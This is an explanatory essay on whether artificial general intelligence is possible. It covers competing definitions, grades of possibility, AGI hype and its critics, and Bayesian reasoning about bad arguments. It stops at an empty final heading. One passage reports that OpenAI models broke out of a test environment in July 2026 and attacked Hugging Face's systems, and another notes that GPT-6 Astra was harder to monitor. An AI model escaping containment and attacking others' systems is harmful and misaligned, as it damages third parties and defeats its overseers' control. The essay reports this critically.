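# Is artificial general intelligence possible? Judging feasibility apart from hype

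## What does it mean to say that AGI is possible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. A person who plays chess can also work out why their opponent has just stormed out of the room, and later put the scene into a novel. That example comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024).

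METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces an early definition of AGI to 1997 writing on international security, where it meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a small group of researchers first rallied around AGI, still hoping for thinking machines while most of the field thought them foolish. Several AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and some people in the industry believe they have reached it. Others think nobody ever will. They disagree partly because "AGI" and "possible" each have several meanings.

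### Three definitions in use

One kind of definition compares a machine with a person across the whole range of thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses a theory of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, and divides cognition into ten domains worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% is AGI. Motor skills and specialist job knowledge do not count. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

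The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is higher than it looks in one respect. No single person outperforms other people at most jobs, so the existence of humans does not by itself show that anything can meet it. The standard is also lower in another respect, because a system could meet it while lacking abilities that nobody pays for.

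ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, and its definition follows his view that a system should be judged by how quickly it learns something new. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, a benchmark score measures skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general capacity to reason.

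Whether an actual system counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions one uses. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president suggested that people may one day look back on it as the first AGI.

Astra comes close to meeting the learning definition. ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. Human testers can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same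 two set-ups (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). However, the definition covers *any* skill, while ARC-AGI-3 samples a set of small, closed puzzle worlds. ARC Prize cautions that a full score does not prove AGI.

By the economic definition, AGI has not yet been achieved. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the newer Astra, and none met the standard for an employee. One research group is a small sample of the economy, but a broader test of a different model supports the same conclusion. In mid-2026, Claude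 Fable 5 matched professionals on 16.1% of a varied set of paid freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best system eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The cognitive definition leaves the question open. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only for models up to GPT-5. Under their weighting, a system that cannot store new long-term memories can never score above 90%, however good it is at mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had yet tested Astra directly on several of the abilities they cover. It also found that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

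If AGI requires only breadth, it has existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that generality is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

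Some researchers conclude that the term "AGI" cannot be usefully defined. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to add up the results. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human intelligence is general. These are serious objections to any attempt to date the arrival of AGI, but they matter less for whether AGI is possible. A machine that could do everything one ordinary, educated adult can do with her mind would clearly be "human-level" on any reasonable reading, and one can ask whether such a machine is possible before settling the borderline cases. From here on, "AGI" means a machine of this kind unless the text says otherwise.

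None of the three definitions mentions consciousness. They concern what a system can do, not whether it has any experience while doing it. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now ask about AGI really want to know whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. On the face of it, something could have either general capability or consciousness without the other. A mouse may well feel pain even though it cannot do algebra, and a machine might solve equations without feeling anything. General capability might still depend on consciousness, but a definition cannot settle whether it does.

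### Grades of possibility

A claim of possibility can be weak or strong. Six grades cover most of what people mean:

1. Free of contradiction: the description is coherent.
2. Allowed by physics: no law of nature forbids it.
3. Computable: some step-by-step procedure can work it out, with no limit on time or memory.
4. Tractable: the time and memory the procedure needs grow manageably as the problem grows.
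5. Affordable: somebody could pay for it.
6. Near: it could happen within years, or a decade or two.

A perpetual motion machine is logically possible, because the idea of a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill contains no contradiction. It is physically impossible, because it would violate the conservation of energy.

The third grade needs some terms from computer science. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that one can follow without judgement or insight. Long multiplication is an algorithm, because a child who applies the rules correctly gets the right answer without knowing why they work. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal computer, a single machine that could carry out any algorithm supplied to it as a program. Laptops, phones and the machines in data centres are all universal computers, except that their memory is finite. They differ in speed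 and storage, but given enough time and storage, each can compute anything the others can. A task is computable if there is an algorithm for it, so a faster chip does not change which tasks are computable. Turing also proved that some well-defined tasks are not computable. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

Physical possibility and computability are different properties. A lump of uranium beside a Geiger counter is an ordinary physical object, but on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no algorithm can predict when the counter will click. (A program can produce clicks with the same statistics, which is enough for many purposes.) Conversely, an algorithm that needs more memory than the observable universe has atoms still counts as computable, even though no physical machine could run it.

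Suppose biologists grew a working brain from human stem cells in a laboratory, gave it senses and educated it. It would be artificial because people made it, and if it could do what an educated adult can do, it would be an AGI, though not a digital computer running a program. A proof that no algorithm can do what human minds do would therefore rule out AGI on digital computers, but not an AGI of this kind. Most people who argue about AGI have digital computers in mind, so an argument against AGI on those machines is serious, but it is narrower than an argument against all AGI.

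Chess shows the difference between a computable problem and a tractable one. Perfect play is computable, because a program could follow every possible line to its end and reason backwards. But mathematicians have proved that, for chess on larger boards, the work grows exponentially with the size of the board. For a problem of size 100, a procedure that needs *n*² steps finishes after 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would need about 40 trillion years to finish the second procedure.

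A tractable task can still be impractical. Weather models divide the air into cells. Halving the width of the cells in all three directions gives eight times as many, and the model must also use time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. This growth is polynomial, so the task is tractable by the usual definition. Yet going from cells a kilometre wide to cells a metre wide multiplies the work by 1,000⁴, or a trillion, which no weather service could afford. Likewise, physicists have turned lead into gold in particle accelerators, but the process costs far more than the gold is worth.

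Something can be affordable but still far off. For example, a wood of three-hundred-year-old oaks costs little more than land and acorns, but one planted now won't be that old until the 2320s.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept one of these grades of possibility but argue against a stronger one. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and so that an algorithm for it exists. But they deny that engineers can find one by machine learning, the method behind today's systems, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples. They give a formal proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a tractable procedure. They take their motto from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, "possible in principle bakes no bread". How far the proof applies to real engineering is disputed.

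### Four claims and their denials

People who say that AGI is "real" or "a fantasy" may be making any of four claims or denying any of them.

| Claim | Denial | What the denial leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Nobody could ever build AGI, by any method | Nothing |
| Someone will build AGI | Nobody ever will | It may be possible, but too expensive, or people may decide against it |
| Someone will build AGI soon | Nobody will build it soon | It may come later |
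| Someone has already built AGI | Nobody has built it yet | It may come next year |

If someone has built AGI, then AGI is possible. But its possibility does not imply that anyone will build it, let alone soon, because cost, war, law or loss of interest could prevent it. A proof that AGI is impossible would refute all four claims, while a failed product launch would refute at most one.

Many well-known critics of AGI deny that it is close, which their readers mistake for denying that it is possible. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a term without a precise meaning that "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". Someone could agree that the term is vague and that AGI is not close, and still think AGI possible. The conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues is likewise about the next few decades. Enthusiasts also confuse the two questions when they treat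 reasons for thinking AGI possible in principle as reasons to expect it soon. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is more careful. It defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, which excludes physical work, and judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

"No one has shown that AGI is possible" is a weaker statement than "AGI is impossible", but people often hear the first as the second. Two geometry problems show the difference. For about two thousand years, mathematicians using only a ruler and compass failed to draw either a square with the same area as a given circle or a regular polygon with seventeen sides. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1796 that the polygon is possible, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the square is not. Nobody could have worked out which was possible from the record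 of failure, because it was the same for both. Lindemann's proof covered every construction anyone might try, including those nobody had thought of. An argument that AGI is impossible has to do the same for every way of building a mind.

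## What have promoters of AGI claimed, and what have their critics concluded?

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence offered for them, whatever the motive. People have made such claims about AI since the 1950s, and much of the writing against AGI is really criticism of its promoters.

### Claims from 1957 to 2026

In November 1957 the social scientist Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He added that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, which is close to what "AGI" means now, though the term did not exist yet. Simon had no financial stake in the claim, but he did have a new field and his own program to promote. That program, the Logic Theorist, written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, gave him some evidence.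 It had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. This was a real achievement in one kind of reasoning, but Simon was extrapolating when he predicted that machines would match the mind's full range. He also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was wrong by three decades.

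By 2025 far more money was at stake. On 21 January, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle held a press conference with President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Hanna and Bender quote SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as saying there that "AGI is coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence and a "golden age" would follow. In the passage they quote, Son neither defined AGI nor gave any reason to think it was close. He had an interest in being believed, because his company was helping to pay for the data centres.

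Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further in March 2026 and said that AGI already existed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed that AGI would be a system able to do Huang's job, that is, to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

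Huang reasoned that Fridman had specified a billion dollars but had not required the company to last. An AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might fail soon afterwards. Huang did not name a company that had done this. He argued by analogy with dot-com-era websites, most of which were no more sophisticated than what an agent can now produce. He also put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent". So AGI had arrived if it meant creating one briefly successful app, but not if it meant doing Huang's job, which was how Fridman had introduced the idea. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, later credited the definition to Huang, but it was Fridman's.

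OpenAI's statements around the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 were more hedged. R&D World reported that in the spring its president, Greg Brockman, had told an interviewer he was "basically 70 to 80% there". At the Astra briefing he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But he left others to decide whether the model qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials did not claim AGI. Days earlier its chief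 executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Journalists disagreed on the definition of AGI behind Brockman's claim. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gave the company's definition as a system that does *all* such work at least as well as humans. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A model could meet one of these standards and fail the other two.

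Unlike Son, OpenAI offered test results from an actual system as evidence. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 scores, Business Standard lists 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. These results do not show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

OpenAI had a large financial stake in the launch. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) put its commitments to new computing capacity at roughly $1.4 trillion, against reported revenue of about $13 billion a year. It also had a rival to overtake. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that OpenAI had not had the leading model for about a year before Astra. Yet OpenAI and its staff also made some statements that went against its commercial interest. The company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, and on 6 September its chief scientist,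 Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

On the same day, Huang again declared that AGI existed, this time without a hedge. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, without defining the term. He congratulated OpenAI and said that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on their way. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". According to The Next Web, both men had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion of shares in its own customers, while Crusoe was raising about $3 billion from investors.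 The article adds that these interests do not make the claim false.

Investors did not act as though the economy was about to change drastically. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next day of trading, although Luria thinks the company is already so large that its share price is a poor guide to the importance of any one model. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg to look instead at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates, so the growth that some AI executives predict would put them near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but remain far below that level. Halperin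 also cited a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This is some evidence against explosive growth soon, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could ever build AGI, since bond investors have no reason to account for a machine that might arrive in 2150.

### A definition based on profit

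The contract that Brockman mentioned was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its main investors. Willison (2026) traces the agreement's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a more concrete definition than the charter's.

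In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The AGI clause in their agreement seems to have ended on 27 April 2026, when they published new payment terms that no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

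The profit test made sense as a way to divide money between two companies, because it let investors collect their return before Microsoft lost its rights. But it has no bearing on whether AGI is possible. A narrow system that was very good at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a machine with all the mental abilities of an educated adult might earn far less if rivals sold equally good ones and drove the price down.

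### What critics establish about words, money and responsibility

Critics of such claims have drawn at least five different conclusions: that the term "AGI" is vague, that its promoters' motives are suspect, that their forecasts are unsupported, that AGI is improbable soon, and that AGI is impossible. They have a strong case on vagueness. Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI range widely and mostly suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. Besides the profit test, they cite Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who was pursuing AGI but said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, adds that nobody can properly contest the claim if neither the definition nor the timescale is clear. Huang's one-line announcement is a good example. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, answered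 within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

Sceptics can change the standard for AGI too. Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* observes that he then turned to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Few well-educated adults could write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, which, according to Roytburg, is one item on the list Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

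The critics' main point about motives is that talk of AGI helps raise money and win political favours, whether or not the speaker is sincere. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later struck out. The AI Now Institute argues that the prospect of AGI sustains investment in very large models, and so strengthens the few companies that already control the necessary data and computing power. The institute recalls that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, hoping for broad advances in AI, and that the initiative failed even by its own standards.

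Both works also object to using AGI as an excuse. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that the climate harm from data centres is worth accepting because AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The AI Now Institute replies that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work, whereas the promise of AGI seems to remove that duty. This is a fair objection to a policy, because a government that lets emissions rise in the belief that a future machine will deal with them is taking a large risk, even if the machine is possible.

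Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about responsibility in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many reports said the models had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues, who are philosophers and computer scientists, object that this wording takes attention away from OpenAI. The company had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. This objection does not depend on any particular view about the prospects of AGI.

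### Forecasts and probabilities

The next two conclusions, that the forecasts are unsupported and that AGI is improbable soon, concern timing. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was good evidence that most researchers did not share the view of companies promising AGI within a year or two. However, the survey predates the systems of 2026, and this result concerns only one method. A researcher could think that larger language models will never be enough and still expect another design to work.

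In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, R&D World reports, Marcus called the investment in AI a "trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. He thinks the premise is wrong because language models fail in odd ways on problems unlike those in their training data. He recommends hybrid systems that combine several kinds of component, as he thinks the mind does. He also questions whether AGI should be the priority, saying it "might not even be the right goal, at least right now".

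Hattiangadi and colleagues respond to a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan and colleagues note that AI already does much of the work of AI research and predict that it will do all of it by 2028. Each generation of systems would then help to build a better one, and progress would accelerate until machines surpassed people. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress depends on many things at once, such as chips, data, training environments and new designs, and that a bottleneck in any of them could stop the process. Progress might also require discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made yet. They argue that nobody, including Chan and colleagues, can give a precise route to AGI. They also see no reason to expect that, if people do not know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, the machines they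 build will manage it.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting a date as early as 2028, but the article words its conclusion more strongly as it goes on. It first calls the companies' claim "highly uncertain" because of the bottlenecks. A few paragraphs later it calls the claim "pure speculation" and concludes that any rational estimate of the probability of catastrophe should be "vanishingly slim". The opening makes the same jump, from calling the expectation of AGI soon "baseless" to concluding that the probability should be "minuscule". But an event can be highly uncertain without being improbable, such as a tossed coin landing heads.

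Even the strongest of these phrases does not mean that AGI is impossible. These critics call the probability of a catastrophe "minuscule", and they think such a catastrophe depends on AGI arriving soon. They see little reason to think that anyone will build AGI "before it is too late" to help with the climate, but all their arguments are consistent with it arriving later.

### How close the critics come to "impossible"

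In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review (2025) writes that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "is not a technology. It's a dream, unmoored from reality." Anything that nobody has built is "not a technology" in this sense. Calling it "a dream, unmoored from reality" could mean that no such machine exists, that the people who expect one have lost touch with the evidence, or that there could never be one, which is how many readers will take it. Heaven is also describing a more capable machine than AGI as defined here, which only has to match an educated adult.

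leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, a repost of the article, includes a plainer remark by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. People are used to hearing that some technology is the future, she says, but in contrast to computers and the internet, "AGI doesn't exist". This was a statement about 2025, and as such it was hard to dispute. Heaven's own comparison is that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory", which describes how people believe in it. A republished extract then dropped the qualification. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) has a headline that calls this fear "just another conspiracy theory". Someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that machines will never be smarter than humans, although even the headline says "soon".

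The AI Now Institute comes closer to calling AGI impossible when it cites the political scientist Henry Farrell and others, who deny that large models could ever have the kind of intelligence found in people, or even in bumble-bees. The institute's reason is that such models cannot create, and can only compress and remix what people have already made. That claim of impossibility covers only large models. The institute leaves open the possibility of AGI in general when it warns that a handful of companies would gain even more power "if AGI ever were achieved".

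Milton Mueller, a specialist in internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued in a 2025 paper that AGI is an illusion that distorts policy. His targets include the beliefs that machines will acquire aims of their own and that superior intelligence would give them unlimited power over the physical world. But someone could reject both and still expect a machine to do the mental work of an educated adult.

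Hanna and Bender call AGI a myth, but they do not argue that it is impossible either. They come nearest to the question when they quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1956 that human beings are "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". They present this as an early example of the field's attempts to inspire awe and do not say whether it is true. If it is true, it is a reason to think AGI is possible, and one unrelated to Nvidia's sales or OpenAI's debts.

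## What does a bad argument for a claim tell us about the claim?

Many people who hear bad arguments for AGI conclude that nobody will ever be able to build it. Logicians call this mistake the argument from fallacy, which means concluding that a claim is false because someone has given a bad argument for it. A child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct even though the method is worthless. Crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2.

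Changing Minds' *A Faulty Proof Refutes His Whole Position* describes rejecting a whole position because of one faulty proof as a debating trick, and warns that someone who is right can still lose an argument by making one faulty claim. *Weak man arguments* (2009) points out that a position needs only one thoroughly good argument, so refuting a weak one does not undermine it. Huang's hypothetical app is a poor reason to think that AGI exists, but a critic who shows this still has to address the other reasons.

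The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream isn't evidence about molecules, but chemists could test the idea, and it was right. "Nvidia sells the chips, so AGI is a fantasy" is the same fallacy.

The source of a claim matters when a listener has little other evidence. A used-car dealer's word that a car has never crashed is weak evidence, because he wants the sale. His motive matters much less if he hands over repair records that the buyer can check. Korb (2003), in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, used probability theory to analyse a range of traditional fallacies and found more merit in them than people generally acknowledge. So after naming a fallacy, one still has to work out how far, if at all, the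 bad argument should change someone's mind.

### Reversed stupidity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in a 2007 blog post, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", that a bad argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a sunny day doesn't turn to night because a complete fool calls it sunny, and Stalin believed that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky also compared bad reasoning to a car with a broken engine, which can't drive backwards at 200 miles an hour however bad the damage. In a later reference page of the same title, Zack_M_Davis adds that faulty reasoning doesn't produce "antitrue" conclusions that one can negate to get the truth. Someone who guesses at random in a true-or-false exam gets about half the answers right, and would have to know the subject to get them all wrong.

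Yudkowsky concluded from this that anyone arguing against an idea should take on its strongest advocates, because even the best idea attracts weak ones. *Weak man arguments* adds that refuting the best argument for a position removes its main support and makes it unlikely that a weaker argument will do better. The same post makes an exception for weak arguments that distract people from more serious issues, and much criticism of AGI hype falls under it. If a minister approves a data centre because of a bad argument, critics should attack that argument, even if physicists have a better one. Refuting it would show that the minister decided badly, but not that AGI is impossible.

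The rule is also hard for an outsider to follow, because identifying an idea's strongest advocates takes some of the knowledge that the outsider lacks. In his post, Yudkowsky named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and himself, from 2003 onwards, as the people critics had to answer on the future of AI.

In a 2011 essay for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Yudkowsky restated the point in terms of evidence. He wrote that many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but that this cannot be evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Otherwise the cults are just as likely to form whether or not aliens exist. When Econlib (2011) quoted the passage, a reader objected that the cults give us a reason to distrust reported sightings, since the witnesses are probably cultists.

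*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, makes a similar objection. It imagines two respected archaeologists, both Mormons, who publish surprising papers on the same day. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aboriginal people. Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first claim, so a Mormon archaeologist might well make it without good evidence. Nobody seems to have such a reason to believe the second, so its author has presumably found some evidence. Now suppose a reader learns that many Mormons interpret their scripture as teaching the Zulu connection too. The second paper is then weaker evidence, and the reader should think the connection less likely than before.

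In this example, learning that people believe a claim for bad reasons lowers its probability. According to the post, bad reasons can cancel evidence that had raised the probability of a claim, but they can never push it below the prior, which is the probability the reader gave the claim before hearing any of the evidence.

### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, makes it possible to test that limit. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, has an example with two bags of sweets. One contains 55 caramels and 45 green sweets, and the other 45 caramels and 55 red ones. Someone picks a bag at random and draws a caramel. This is slightly more likely with the first bag (0.55) than with the second (0.45). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio,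 about 1.22. In general, it is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds on the first bag were 1 to 1 before the draw, so they are now 1.22 to 1. Odds of *r* to 1 equal a probability of *r* / (*r* + 1), which here is 0.55. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

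Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that AGI is feasible, meaning that people could build it by some method. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works. Each row starts again from 0.5.

| What the reader takes into account | Probability if AGI is feasible | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer vouches for AGI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
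| The engineer would have vouched for it either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Most public arguments for AGI are weak | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| The most careful advocates search for years and find only bad arguments | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

**Discredited testimony.** The reader first trusts the engineer and moves from 0.5 to 0.8, then learns that his company sells AI and that he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. His testimony now has a ratio of 1, so belief returns to 0.5. The Zulu paper loses its force in the same way. A reader who never trusted the engineer should stay at 0.5. Falling to 0.2 on learning about the company would be a mistake, because his testimony never raised that reader's belief. A real case resembles this one when the speaker has a strong motive and offers little besides their word, as Son did at the launch of Stargate.

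A motive does not always reduce the ratio to 1. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* points out that even a clever person who has already decided what to conclude will find it hard to argue convincingly for something false. Suppose a salesman can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A convincing case from him then has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. This applies only when a speaker has made a convincing case, not when he has merely announced that AGI is coming.

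**Weak public arguments.** Most popular arguments about most subjects are poor. *What are the limits of the weak man* observes that a three-sentence argument is unlikely to be very good but is much more likely to spread than a long one. Bad arguments for AGI would therefore be common whether or not it was feasible. They might be slightly less common if it were feasible, because more good arguments would be available, so the table uses 0.90 if AGI is feasible and 0.95 if it is not. Seeing a bad argument of this kind lowers the reader's belief by little more than one percentage point. Keynote speeches, advertisements and social media posts resemble this case.

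This small effect can easily look large if it is counted repeatedly. If twenty executives give the same weak speech, and a reader treats each one as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.95, the reader's belief falls to about 0.25. But the executives are copying one another and answering to similar investors, so after the first speech, the other nineteen are expected whether or not the claim is true. They should change the reader's belief by almost nothing.

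Bad arguments are evidence against AGI's feasibility if the most careful advocates, with plenty of time and every reason to succeed, find nothing better. In the table, this happens with probability 0.2 if AGI is feasible and 0.6 if it isn't, so the reader's belief that it is feasible falls from a prior of 0.5 to 0.25. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* says that belief can never fall below the prior. A comment under the post disputes this for the same reason, arguing that if people with a strong motive have looked hard for evidence and found very little, the evidence probably does not exist.

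*Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the mathematical reason. Before the search begins, the average of the reader's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal their present belief. So if finding a good argument would raise that belief, failing to find one must lower it. In this example, the advocates find a good argument with probability 0.8 if AGI is feasible and 0.4 if it isn't, so with equal odds they succeed with probability 0.6. Success would raise the reader's belief from 0.5 to two-thirds, and failure would lower it to 0.25. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. As the summary in *Rationality* puts it, absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, although it may be very weak.

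So the limit proposed in the LessWrong post holds for testimony that people would have given anyway, but not for every kind of bad support. A second exception, also from the comments, is a speaker who is wrong more often than chance, such as a pathological liar. If they said something was true, that would be evidence that it is false. Promoters of a technology are unlikely to be wrong this often, because they will make any claim that helps sell it, true or false.

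To count a failed search for good arguments as evidence against AGI's feasibility, one would have to show that its best advocates had looked hard, that they would probably have found a good argument if AGI were feasible, and that they found none. This requires examining the most careful case for feasibility, which starts from physics and the brain, no matter how many bad sales pitches there are.

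### Faint praise and weak evidence

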